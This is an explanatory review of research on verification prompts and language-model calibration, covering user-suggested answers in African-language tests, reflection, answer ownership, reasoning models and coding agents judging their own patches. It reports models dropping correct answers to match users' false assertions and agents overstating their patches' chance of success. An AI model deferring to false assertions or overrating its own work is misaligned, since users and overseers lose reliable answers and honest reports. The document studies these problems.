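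The prompt made answers 22% to 46% longer, so some of the improvement may come from the extra reasoning rather than the checking itself. The choice of proposed answer made little difference. On math problems, proposing 2025 worked about as well as proposing 1, and on GPQA-Diamond, proposing an option known to be false worked about as well as proposing a random one. This suggests that the models rarely just adopted the proposed answer. If they had done so often, random options would have worked better than false ones, because a random option is right a quarter of the time.

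With Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the method reached 94.9% on GPQA-Diamond and cut errors by about 30%. But the test has only 198 questions, so the model made 10 errors instead of about 14, which could easily be due to chance. The smaller models' consistent gains on math are stronger evidence.

Wu and Yao didn't measure confidence. The extra right answers would reduce overconfidence if confidence stayed the same, but a model that has just rejected one answer might state more confidence in the next one. For important decisions, Wu and Yao suggest accepting an answer only if the ordinary and verification prompts both produce it. Agreement could serve as a measure of confidence, though they don't report how often the agreed answers are right.

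### When the user names a wrong answer

Wu and Yao warn the model in their prompt that the proposed answer may be wrong, but users are often more insistent about the answers they suggest. In *AfriSyCo* (September 2026), Awuni, Gyening and Owusu tested whether instructing a model to verify protects it from a user's false suggestion.

Seven open-weight models answered 100 four-option questions in each of six African languages: Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Swahili, Twi and Yoruba. The follow-up test used only the 1,415 cases in which a model's first answer was correct. In each case, a second message named one of the wrong options and asked the model to answer again. The message either presented that option as a possibility ("Candidate answer") or asserted that it was right ("Correct answer"). Half of the messages also included an instruction such as "Verify the question independently before answering."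 The question and options were in the African language, and the rest of the message was in English.

The table shows how often the models switched to the wrong target, averaged over three sets of wordings.

| How the message presented the target | No verification instruction | With verification instruction |
|---|---|---|
| As a possible answer | 54.1% | 26.8% |
| As the correct answer | 74.7% | 67.0% |

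The instruction halved the switching rate when the user suggested the target, but lowered it by only about eight points when the user asserted it. The gap between the two framings therefore grew from 20.5 to 40.2 points, which Awuni and colleagues describe as verification strengthening the effect of assertion. However, the instruction didn't make the models more likely to choose the target under either framing.

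The protection was probably weak in part because the models had to reply with only an answer. Unlike Wu and Yao's models, they could not write out a check, so "verify" worked more as a hint about how much to trust the suggestion than as a procedure to follow.

Many of the correct first answers were also probably lucky guesses. The models were right in 1,415 of 4,200 attempts, or 34%, when guessing would give 25%. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, about two thirds of their correct answers were guesses. A model can reasonably abandon a guess when a user offers another answer, so Awuni and colleagues repeated the questions with the options in a different order and looked separately at the 611 cases in which the model was right again. Assertion had a slightly larger effect in those cases, 34.8 points compared with 30.4 overall, so guessing doesn't explain the models'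 deference to confident claims.

Wording made a large difference. Averaged over the two framings, the verification instruction lowered switching by 13.8 points when it said "Verify the question independently", by 11.5 when it said "Check", and by 27 when it said "Solve". Telling the model to solve the question again may work better than telling it to check, but the sentences that named the target also differed between these versions. The largest difference came from a separate experiment with follow-ups in the African languages. When Awuni and colleagues rephrased a Twi message endorsing the wrong answer, Qwen3 8B chose that answer in 2 of 48 cases instead of 34.

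Models varied almost as much. Assertion raised switching by 9 points in Afrique-Llama 8B and by 47 in Qwen3 8B. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B was more susceptible than the instruction-trained version (45 points against 13). The results by language are less detailed. In the experiment with African-language messages, flatly endorsing an answer led to 29.3 points more switching than mentioning it and asking the model to verify it. Excluding Twi, the difference was 32.2 points, which implies a difference of only about 14 points for Twi.

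A useful verification instruction would make models reject false suggestions while still accepting true ones. Awuni and colleagues tested suggestions in 2,626 cases where the first answer was wrong. Each suggestion named either the correct option or another wrong one. Endorsing the suggestion, rather than mentioning it and asking the model to verify it, increased acceptance of true and false suggestions by about the same amount. The two prompts differ in both the assertion and the verification request, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either. But the results give no sign that models distinguished good suggestions from bad ones any better when asked to verify. They may have just become less willing to follow any suggestion. The study did not measure calibration.

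### Checking after the model has answered

Many users ask for a check only after they have read the answer. Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of Iterative Prompting on Truthfulness*, tested this with GPT-3.5, an older model. They gave it multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and then asked "Are you sure?" up to nine times. After the first repetition, accuracy fell from about 70% to 45% and stayed low. ECE, calculated from the token probability of the chosen option, rose from 0.17 to 0.30.

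Krishna and colleagues describe the model as increasingly overconfident, but its confidence probably fell. If it was overconfident at all levels, as their plots indicate, its average confidence was about 87% before the question and 75% after it. Accuracy fell twice as far, so the model became more overconfident even though its confidence dropped.

A more careful version of the instruction told the model to "Evaluate the facts behind your answer", correct any mistakes and keep its first response if it found none. It did no better than "Are you sure?", and the pattern of results was much the same.

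Krishna and colleagues attribute the damage to apologies. GPT-3.5 began every reply to "Are you sure?" with an apology, even when its first answer was right, and then often changed the answer to fit. When they repeated the original question instead, only 44% of replies began with an apology, and accuracy rose from 69.1% to 74.2% over ten rounds. Repeating the question with a request for further facts eliminated apologies and raised accuracy from 68.7% to 73.7%. Repeating the question also avoided the sharp rise in calibration error that followed "Are you sure?" However, the apologies may not be the cause, since "Are you sure?" suggests that something is wrong with the answer in a way that repeating the question doesn't.

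GPT-4 showed the opposite problem in *Evaluating Large Language Models through Role-Guide and Self-Reflection* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The paper's method, RoSe, uses a single prompt with up to three steps. The model answers and states its confidence, reflects on the answer and states its confidence again, then reflects once more after reading a hint, such as a classmate's opinion.

In one example, an English grammar question asks what someone wants to know when Linda replies, "I'm going to the countryside to visit my uncle." The correct option is "how you plan to spend your weekends", but GPT-4 chose "when you are leaving for the countryside" with 90% confidence. On reflection, it kept this answer and raised its confidence to 95%. It then read that a classmate had chosen a third option, which was also wrong. GPT-4 rejected the classmate's answer and kept its own, now with 99% confidence.

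The averages show the same rise in confidence. The table compares GPT-4 Turbo's first answers with its answers after one reflection, without any hint.

| Questions | Accuracy, first / after reflection (%) | Stated confidence, first / after reflection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English grammar | 91.1 / 91.6 | 88.9 / 96.8 |
| Chinese law | 33.4 / 33.6 | 84.9 / 92.0 |

Reflection turned slight underconfidence on the grammar questions into overconfidence of about five points. On the law questions, overconfidence grew from 52 points to 58. Accuracy rose by half a point or less, though Zhao, Wang and colleagues take the increase as a sign that GPT-4 can correct itself.

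A misleading hint could raise confidence while accuracy fell. When the prompt for the law questions gave a randomly chosen letter as the answer, accuracy dropped from 38.5% at the first step to 34.7% at the third, while confidence rose from 80.2% to 94.0%. The prompt asks for all three steps at once, so GPT-4 might have written rising confidence numbers only because each step is supposed to improve on the last.

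### "Could you be wrong?"

A user can also ask a model for doubts about its answer without asking for a new one. In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) tried this in July 2025 by replying to GPT-4o's answers with the title question. The approach draws on research in which people consider why their own judgments might be mistaken.

Hills gives three examples. In the first, GPT-4o assigned the words "home" and "children" to Sara and "salary" and "office" to John. When asked whether it could be wrong, it replied that it had followed traditional gender stereotypes. In the second, it answered a medical question about a disorder of the Glianorex, an organ that researchers had invented for a test. It chose one of the proposed patients, and wrote that the disorder appeared to be fictional only after the follow-up question. In the third, it described the "too much choice" effect, the idea that people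 choose less readily or are less satisfied when they have more options. Its first reply presented only supporting evidence, though an analysis of 50 experiments had found an average effect of virtually zero. It described the controversy only after the follow-up question.

Hills got similar results across more than ten runs of each case, and comparable results with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The examples show that a model can produce relevant objections that it left out of its first reply. Hills didn't score accuracy or calibration, so we can't tell from these examples whether the question improves either.

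All three examples also started with a flawed answer. A fair test would include good answers, to see whether the model raises equally persuasive doubts about them, since GPT-3.5 apologized for correct answers. "Could you be wrong?" is still safer for a user who treats the reply as a list of points to check and doesn't automatically replace the first answer. The human research that Hills cites supports this use. In an experiment by Herzog and Hertwig, people considered how their first estimate might be wrong and made a second one, and the benefit came from combining the two.

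### Whose answer the model is checking

GPT-3.5 gave up correct answers too readily, and GPT-4 became more confident in wrong ones. An experiment led by Google DeepMind researchers may explain how models can do both. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice that supposedly came from another model of known accuracy and let it answer again, with its first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". They measured confidence by token probability, rescaled to match accuracy.

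Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden, but only 13.1% when it was visible. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence by about 21 points, though the answer contained no new evidence. When the prompt attributed the answer to another model, Gemma switched about as often with the answer visible (33.2%) as with it hidden (31.3%), so the visibility of an answer alone doesn't explain the effect.

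Contrary advice had too strong an effect. Suppose a model is 80% confident in option A, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses B. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence in A should become

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$$

This is a drop of 17 points. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma lowered its confidence after opposing advice by an average of 2.58 times the correct amount, which would take it to about 37% in this example. After supporting advice, it adjusted by 1.1 times the correct amount. GPT-4o also favored its own answers when they were visible and overreacted to opposing advice.

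The error a check causes may therefore depend on its wording. "Reflect on your answer" leaves the model's own answer visible and gives no reason to doubt it, so confidence rises. "Are you sure?" sounds like disagreement, so the model may give up its answer too easily. But Kumaran and colleagues did not test these phrases.

In June 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the effect of ownership more directly by comparing models' confidence in the same answers when presented as the model's own and as the user's. The table gives averages over six open-weight models on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

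| Measure of confidence | Extra confidence in "own" answer (points) | ECE, own answer (× 100) | ECE, user's answer (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 | 28.8 | 19.0 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 60.8 | 42.9 |
| Words from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 50.1 | 24.0 |

The size of the effect depended on the model. For stated percentages, it was 35 points in Qwen3 30B, 11 in GPT-5.2 and less than 2 in Llama 3.1 70B. When GPT-5.2 chose from the verbal scale, it was 22 points. The effect also appeared on math problems, common misconceptions and questions without answer options, though it was usually smaller there. Part of the effect might come from the wording, since the prompts asked about "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other.

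These results may seem to conflict with AfriSyCo because the experiments tested different situations. In AfriSyCo, models readily adopted a user's answer that differed from the one they had just given. In the ownership experiments, the user's message contained only one answer to assess, and the user didn't argue for it.

As a remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues move the model's answer into a user message before asking how confident the model is. A user can do this by opening a new conversation, pasting in the question and the answer, and asking how likely the answer is to be correct. This requires no training, and accuracy stays the same because the answer doesn't change.

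Calibration may have improved mostly because the models gave lower confidence ratings overall. They rated all four options for each question, and only one was right, so their average confidence should have been 25%. When the answers appeared as the models' own, the ratings for the four options added up to about 315%, or 79% per option. This was 54 points too high, so almost any reduction would help. Taking 18.1 points off every rating would improve the Brier score by 2 × 0.181 × 0.54 − 0.181², or about 0.16, compared with the actual improvement of 0.195. Most of the benefit could therefore come from a uniform reduction, which would not help an underconfident model.

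How an earlier answer is presented may also affect accuracy. For programming tasks, where an arbitrary first answer is of little use, Wu and Yao had a model write a solution and then check it in a second request. In one version, they showed the model its earlier reasoning and solution and asked it to improve them. In Verification-First, they showed it only the solution, labelled "initial solution" with no mention of who wrote it, and asked the model to check it and solve the problem again if necessary. On HumanEval, a set of short problems, Llama 3.1 8B solved 81.1% with a single request, 85.9% when it revised its own reasoning and 90.2% with Verification-First. On a second set, MBPP, the figures were 56.8%, 56.2% and 61.5%. Hiding the earlier reasoning may matter more here than hiding the author, since a model that can see a flawed argument may repeat the flaw.

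## Verification prompts given to reasoning models

Reasoning models often check their work before answering, so an instruction to verify may be redundant. Fact-and-Reflection prompting barely helped the two reasoning models that Fang and colleagues tested, and Verification-First prompting gave Gemini 3 Pro Preview only a small gain that could be due to chance. A prefix could still change how confident a reasoning model is, even if it corrects no answers.

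### Four prompts on four reasoning models

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared four prompts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The basic prompt asked only for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The other three were a chain-of-thought prompt, a multi-step prompt that asked for a justification and a confidence at every step, and a Top-K prompt that asked for five guesses before a final answer.

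The questions came from ARC-Challenge (school science), StrategyQA, GPQA, SimpleQA and five subjects from MMLU. SimpleQA contains only short factual questions that GPT-4 had got wrong at least once.

On average, the choice of prompt made little difference to accuracy or calibration, though o3-mini answered slightly more questions correctly with the chain-of-thought and multi-step prompts. Mei and colleagues explain that step-by-step prompts help ordinary models by getting them to reason, which reasoning models do anyway. The paper shows the results for each prompt only in charts, so the exact size of these effects is unclear.

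None of the four prompts tells the model to verify facts or look for errors. The multi-step prompt comes closest, because the model has to justify and rate each step. The experiment is therefore good evidence that asking a reasoning model to reason is redundant, but weaker evidence about asking it to check.

Question difficulty had a much larger effect. All four models got over 90% right on ARC-Challenge and MMLU and less than 40% on SimpleQA, but their stated confidence on the harder sets was still typically above 85%. If a model's stated confidence is constant and too high, each point of lost accuracy adds a point to its ECE. Gemini came close to this, with a correlation of −1 between accuracy and ECE across the five sets. Claude, the best calibrated of the four overall, had a weaker correlation of −0.69.

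### Top-K helped three models and hurt Claude

The Top-K prompt was the main exception to the finding that prompts hardly matter. For o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini, it led to lower calibration error than the other prompts, with about the same accuracy. These models were overconfident, so the improvement probably came from lower stated confidence.

Claude became less accurate and less well calibrated with Top-K, though it was still the best calibrated of the four models, by a smaller margin. Top-K also harmed the better-calibrated model, LLaMA 3, in the SteerConf experiments. But lower confidence can't explain Claude's loss of accuracy. Mei and colleagues suggest that considering false alternatives may lead Claude to switch to one of them.

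Asking for five guesses also doesn't suit most of these questions. StrategyQA has only two possible answers, and most multiple-choice questions in the other sets have four. Only SimpleQA's open questions allow five real alternatives. A test that matched the number of guesses to the number of options might give different results.

### Asking a second session to find the flaws

Mei and colleagues also tested a more direct form of verification. After a model had answered, they opened a new session of the same model, showed it the reasoning and answer of "the first model", and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The second session could not change the answer, so accuracy stayed the same. This check is a second request made after the answer, not a prefix.

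The researchers wrote three versions of the request. The neutral version asked the model to think about the reasoning, and the critical version told it to identify the flaws. The third version was also critical but hid the first session's confidence. They left out Gemini because it did not sufficiently support analysis of its reasoning.

On average across the three remaining models, the neutral request made ECE slightly worse and both critical requests improved it. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini accounted for the improvement, especially on SimpleQA. Claude's calibration got worse, most clearly on SimpleQA and StrategyQA, and the share of its confidence ratings between 90% and 95% nearly doubled.

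o3-mini and Claude responded differently to verification requests on a GPQA chemistry question. o3-mini chose a wrong option with 95% confidence. Its confidence stayed the same after the neutral request, but fell to 75% when it was told to find flaws, and to 80% when its earlier confidence was also hidden. Claude chose a different wrong option with 90% confidence and raised its confidence to 95% under all three requests. It reported no significant flaws in the reasoning.

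The prompts attributed the reasoning to another model, so Claude's rise in confidence is hard to explain as defending an answer labelled as its own. The new session may have found the argument convincing because it would have reasoned the same way.

The gains for the other two models could come from a general reduction in confidence. "Identify the flaws" implies that the answer has flaws, much as "Are you sure?" does. On SimpleQA, where most answers were wrong, almost any reduction in confidence would improve ECE. On the easier StrategyQA questions, average ECE got slightly worse when the critical request didn't include the earlier confidence, as it might with a general reduction. Without a measure of discrimination such as AUROC, the results can't show whether the models found flaws mainly in wrong answers.

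### Training compared with prompting

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, compared the effect of prompts with that of training. They tested eight models of three kinds:

- ordinary instruction-trained models: Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-V3
- models that learned to reason by imitating long written reasoning, a form of supervised training: R1-Distill-Qwen 14B and 32B
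- models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results: DeepCoder 14B, Skywork 32B and DeepSeek-R1

The Qwen-based models allow a fairly close comparison, because DeepCoder and Skywork are further-trained versions of the two imitation-trained models.

The first prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, an answer and a confidence percentage. The second asked for a probability between 0 and 1 instead of a percentage. The third, called self-reflection, had the model answer first and then evaluate its confidence in reply to a second message.

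Each table cell gives the ECE (× 100) averaged over the percentage, probability and self-reflection measures of confidence. The reasoning tests cover competition math, two sets of graduate-level questions, and logic puzzles. SimpleQA and FreshQA test factual knowledge.

| Training | Reasoning tests | SimpleQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-trained | 51 / 50 / 41 | 59 / 59 / 51 | 41 / 40 / 34 |
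| Reasoning by imitation | 27 / 28 / 24 | 71 / 70 / 73 | 50 / 51 / 46 |
| Reasoning by reinforcement | 19 / 19 / 21 | 55 / 54 / 65 | 42 / 42 / 39 |

On the reasoning tests, training made a larger difference than any prompt. The averages somewhat exaggerate the effect of reinforcement learning because DeepSeek-R1 is far larger than the other reasoning models. But among the 14-billion-parameter models, ECE with the first prompt was 57 for the instruction-trained model, 31 for the imitation-trained one and 26 for DeepCoder. Switching from a percentage to a probability changed the averages by about a point.

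Training had such a large effect mainly because it produced more right answers. On the competition math problems, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was right 9.7% of the time and had an ECE of 75. The imitation-trained model of the same size was right 65.7% of the time and had an ECE of 24. If both models were overconfident at every confidence level, their average confidence was about 85% and 90%, respectively. In that case, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank because accuracy rose much more than confidence did. A prefix is unlikely to raise accuracy on these problems by 56 points.

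Reinforcement learning had a different effect on Skywork. Skywork solved only 51.3% of the same problems, fewer than the imitation-trained model it started from, but its ECE was lower, at 18. By the same estimate, its average confidence was about 70%, lower than its predecessor's. Its AUROC was higher, 0.93 against 0.81, so it was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The set contains only 60 problems, each run five times, but Skywork also had a lower ECE than its predecessor on the other three reasoning tests.

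Training brought no such gain on factual questions. The imitation-trained models had a higher ECE than the instruction-trained ones on both SimpleQA and FreshQA, and only DeepSeek-R1 was clearly better calibrated than its instruction-trained counterpart. This was partly because the reasoning models rarely declined to answer. Across the two sets, the 32-billion-parameter instruction-trained model left 2,492 questions unanswered, while the two reasoning models of that size left 76 and 63. When the small reasoning models attempted questions that the instruction-trained models had declined, they were right less than 4% of the time.

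Permission to say "I don't know" may therefore help a reasoning model more than another request to reason, although in the I-CALM experiments it also led GPT-5 mini to give many fewer right answers.

### Why self-reflection helped on FreshQA

Self-reflection mostly helped the instruction-trained models that had not been trained to reason, lowering their average ECE by about ten points on the reasoning tests. Much of this drop came from the competition math problems, where the ECE of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 75 to 29. Self-reflection raised DeepSeek-R1's ECE on five of the six test sets, with the largest increase on SimpleQA, from 32 to 55. R1 answered about 30% of SimpleQA correctly under the first prompt. If self-reflection left that accuracy unchanged, R1's average confidence rose from roughly 62% to 85%, a larger rise than self-reflection caused in GPT-4.

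Self-reflection worsened the calibration of all five reasoning models on SimpleQA but improved it for four on FreshQA. FreshQA asks about facts that may change over time, and some of its questions rest on false premises. The three instruction-trained models became better calibrated on both. On FreshQA, self-reflection lowered ECE by 5 to 15 points for the 14-billion-parameter models and by 4 to 7 points for the 32-billion-parameter models. It lowered DeepSeek-V3's ECE by 2 points and raised DeepSeek-R1's by 2.

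Zeng and colleagues suggest that the false premises, or the difficulty of the questions, may explain the contrast. A model can notice a false premise on a second look. If a question asks when an event took place, for example, the model may supply a date and only then realize that the event never happened. With an obscure SimpleQA question, rereading a wrong date doesn't reveal the error. Smaller models may also accept more false premises at first, which would leave more to catch on reflection. Comparing FreshQA's false-premise questions with the rest would test this possible explanation.

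### Longer reasoning and confidence in wrong answers

If checking improved calibration, longer reasoning should improve it too. Mei and colleagues tested this by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini low, medium and high amounts of reasoning. From low to high, average accuracy on GPQA rose by 10.8 points and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5 points. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence must have risen by about five points, which offset roughly half of the calibration improvement from higher accuracy.

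On SimpleQA, longer reasoning increased accuracy only slightly but increased expected calibration error (ECE) much more. A model can't work out an obscure date by reasoning longer, but the extra reasoning may make its guess look better supported.

The researchers also looked at questions that the models got wrong at every level of reasoning. Accuracy on those questions is zero, so ECE equals the average confidence. With longer reasoning, it rose by 7 points in o3-mini and 2 in Claude, so the models became more confident in errors they failed to correct. Confidence in right answers may have risen just as much, so discrimination didn't necessarily get worse.

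Zeng and colleagues found that, within a single model, the answers to science questions that had the longest reasoning were less often correct and had lower stated confidence. Models presumably reason longer on hard questions, so this doesn't show that length itself lowers confidence.

### A scoring problem in KalshiBench

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) makes the strongest claim against extended reasoning, that it makes calibration worse. Nel built KalshiBench from 300 yes-or-no questions on Kalshi, a US prediction market, whose outcomes became known in October or November 2025, after the models' training data ended. Of the five models tested, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting had the worst ECE, 39.5, though its accuracy was similar to that of the others. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best, 12.0.

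The experiment can't isolate the effect of extended reasoning because it didn't test any model both with and without it. The five models each come from a different company and differ in many other ways. All five were also prompted to write out their reasoning before answering.

Every prompt included the instruction "Be calibrated", with an explanation of what that means. Nel takes the poor results as a failure to follow this instruction. But because no prompt omitted it for comparison, the results can't show whether it helped, hurt or had no effect. Nel used only this one prompt, whereas another forecasting study compared 38.

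The scoring probably also contains an error. The prompt asked for the probability that the outcome would be "yes", even when the model's own answer was "no". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave "yes" a probability below 50% only once, so it almost certainly reported its confidence in its own answer instead. A correct "no" with 95% confidence would then be scored as a confident error, because it would count as a 95% forecast of "yes".

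The other models show the same mismatch to different degrees. The last column of the table gives average confidence minus accuracy, counting 5% for "yes" as 95% for "no". This measure does not depend on a model's interpretation of the request.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Reported ECE (× 100) | "No" answers | Forecasts below 50% | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3 | 12.0 | 191 | 177 | 4.5 |
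| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3 | 28.4 | 204 | 42 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 65.7 | 29.7 | 228 | 117 | 16.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1 | 29.8 | 211 | 70 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3 | 39.5 | 231 | 1 | 14.8 |

By this measure, GPT-5.2 was about 15 points overconfident and Qwen3 slightly more so. The paper's figures for GPT-5.2's most confident answers conflict in the same way. One table lists 33.7% accuracy for answers given with over 90% confidence, but another lists an error rate of 27.7%, which implies about 72% accuracy.

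Nel's conclusion could still be correct. GPT-5.2, Qwen3 and Kimi-K2, which Nel describes as using extended or enhanced reasoning, were more overconfident than Claude and DeepSeek even after this correction. But differences between the companies' models could explain that just as well. The reported ECE of 39.5 shouldn't count as evidence about reasoning.

### Current models with and without thinking

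A fairer test runs the same model with and without thinking. Duan, Lin and colleagues did this with three open models in *General Decision Models* (October 2026). They built their benchmark, JEVal, to evaluate a new type of model that chooses among fixed options without writing text, and included ordinary language models for comparison. The models answered 10,938 questions and stated a probability for every option. For models run both ways, the table gives the result without thinking, then the result with it.

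| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE (× 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 61.4 / 70.7 | 25.3 / 17.2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 73.8 / 79.5 | 17.0 / 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8 / 79.7 | 19.2 / 14.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna, without thinking only | 80.9 | 11.6 |
| GPT-6 Sol, without thinking only | 79.9 | 13.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, with thinking only | 80.4 | 7.8 |

Thinking improved overall calibration in all three models tested with and without it, but mostly because it produced more correct answers. For Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek, accuracy rose by more than expected calibration error (ECE) fell, so higher accuracy alone could account for the improvement. For Qwen3.8, ECE fell by about one point more than accuracy rose.

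The overall figures hide large differences between subjects. This table gives ECE (× 100) without and with thinking.

| Questions | Qwen3.5 4B | Qwen3.8 27B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 48.3 / 21.6 | 45.8 / 10.8 | 48.1 / 20.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 46.6 / 20.6 | 35.8 / 10.5 | 32.7 / 15.8 |
| Medical exams | 22.9 / 8.5 | 12.9 / 2.8 | 11.3 / 6.5 |
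| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 33.2 / 26.2 | 14.8 / 15.7 | 17.5 / 21.0 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 17.6 / 21.7 | 3.8 / 13.7 | 6.3 / 9.2 |

Thinking helped most on questions that require several steps of reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, it raised Qwen3.8's accuracy from 46.5% to 80.3%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 92% without thinking and 91% with it. By the same estimate, the other two models' confidence also barely changed. Their confidence was far too high without thinking, and became more appropriate with it because they answered more questions correctly.

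The reverse happened on FEVER, where the model reads a passage of evidence and judges whether it supports a claim. This task is close to the checking that a verification prefix requests, but thinking made all three models less accurate. Qwen3.8's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 85.5% while its estimated confidence stayed at about 99%, so its ECE rose by ten points. When the evidence is already in the prompt, longer reasoning may add little and may lead the model to abandon a correct judgment. Each of these sets has about 200 questions, so DeepSeek's two-point loss on FEVER and the small increases in ECE on TruthfulQA could be due to chance.

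The two GPT-6 models were fairly well calibrated on hard science questions even without thinking. Luna got 79.3% of GPQA-Diamond right with an ECE of 7.1, lower than that of any of the three open models with thinking. Duan and colleagues didn't run either GPT-6 model with thinking, so it is unclear whether thinking would improve their calibration or just make them more confident.

They also did not add a verification prefix in either mode. Other 2026 experiments tested added instructions on recent models, such as I-CALM's prompt on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the OptimismBench warning on GPT-5.4. Those instructions mainly encouraged abstention or warned about bias, and did not ask the model to check its facts before answering.

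Thinking did make probabilities far more accurate when the models could calculate them. In another test, Duan and colleagues wrote 100 problems that stated how common each of four labels was and how likely each was to produce a certain clue, which was all the models needed to apply Bayes' rule. Qwen3.8's probability for the most likely label was off by an average of 12.4 points without thinking and 0.8 points with it. An ordinary factual question doesn't include the figures a model would need to calculate its own chance of being wrong.

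## Asking agents to look for errors and conflicting evidence

An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools to read files, run commands or search the web. Its confidence is the estimated chance that the whole task will succeed. When an agent fixes a bug, for example, success usually means that the finished code passes a set of tests, and one wrong edit can make the code fail even if the other steps were good.

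An agent told to check its answer can open another file or look up another source, whereas a model without tools can only reread its own text and recall more facts. But new evidence doesn't automatically make a model better calibrated. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) looked at questions that a small Qwen model got wrong both with and without tools. On factual questions, its average confidence in those wrong answers rose from 88% without tools to 90% when a prompt told it to use web search, and to 95% after it was trained to search. On math problems, a prompt to use code lowered its average confidence in wrong answers from 97% to 91%. However, the same prompt lowered accuracy on the whole set from 63% to 49%, so the model may well have become more overconfident overall.

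### Estimating success before, during and after a coding task

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software problems that require changes to 107 lines of code on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each wrote a patch for every task and succeeded on 35%, 22% and 27% of them, respectively. A second agent running the same model then estimated the patch's chance of success. It could explore the code but not change it.

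The second agent made some of these estimates before any work began, when it had only the task description and the original code. It made others after a quarter, half or three quarters of the first agent's steps, and the rest after the patch was complete. For the finished patch, the average estimate was 73% from the GPT reviewer, 77% from Gemini and 61% from Claude.

Seeing the patch did not help the reviewers distinguish good patches from bad ones. AUROC fell from 0.62 before the attempt to 0.58 after it for GPT, from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini, and from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude, though none of these differences is statistically significant. For one task, involving a dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser, the estimated chance of success before the attempt was 45%, because the solver would need to know the exact name of a Chromium setting. After reading a plausible patch, the reviewer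 put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a patch that looks right draws attention away from what makes the task hard.

Estimates of success fell as the work went on, from 67% to 47% for GPT and from 58% to 17% for Claude. They fell almost equally for successful and failed attempts, so the decline gave little warning of failure. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked agents for an estimate after every tool call and found the opposite trend. All the Claude Sonnet models they tested became more overconfident as they progressed. The prompts may explain part of the difference, since Kaddour and colleagues told their second agent to consider signs of confusion.

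The models' overconfidence doesn't come from favoring their own work. In a test on 25 tasks, GPT estimated a 74% chance of success for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's. Gemini estimated 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's. Both models rated GPT's patches higher, and those patches did succeed more often in the full experiment.

### Telling the reviewer to find bugs

Another version of the review prompt told the agent "Your job is to find problems" and asked it to look for flaws before estimating the chance of success. The table compares the ordinary review with this bug-hunting review. ECE is on its original 0-to-1 scale.

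| Model | Overconfidence (points) | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 39 / 26 | 0.42 / 0.30 | 0.40 / 0.31 | 0.58 / 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55 / 40 | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.65 / 0.51 | 0.51 / 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34 / 20 | 0.37 / 0.24 | 0.36 / 0.26 | 0.55 / 0.64 |

Calibration improved for all three models but remained poor. Using each model's actual success rate as the predicted probability for every patch would have produced Brier scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20, better than those of any of the bug-hunting reviews.

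A task from the OpenLibrary project shows how the instruction can help. The patch was meant to add an identifier to search results, and it added one field to the list that the search fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success, noting that the code treated other identifiers the same way. The bug-hunting reviewer read further and found that `get_doc`, which builds the response, would leave out the new field. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

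Such discoveries should lower confidence mainly in bad patches. For GPT, the instruction lowered confidence almost equally, by 12 points on failed patches and 11 on successful ones. The drops were 18 and 5 points for Gemini, and 16 and 8 for Claude. These two models may have become better at recognizing failures, but with only 22 and 27 successful patches to compare, the differences could be due to chance.

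The agents could have achieved most of the improvement in the Brier score without finding any errors or conflicting evidence. Lowering every estimate by the same average amount would have improved the score by about 0.08 for GPT, 0.14 for Gemini and 0.08 for Claude. The actual improvements were 0.09, 0.14 and 0.10.

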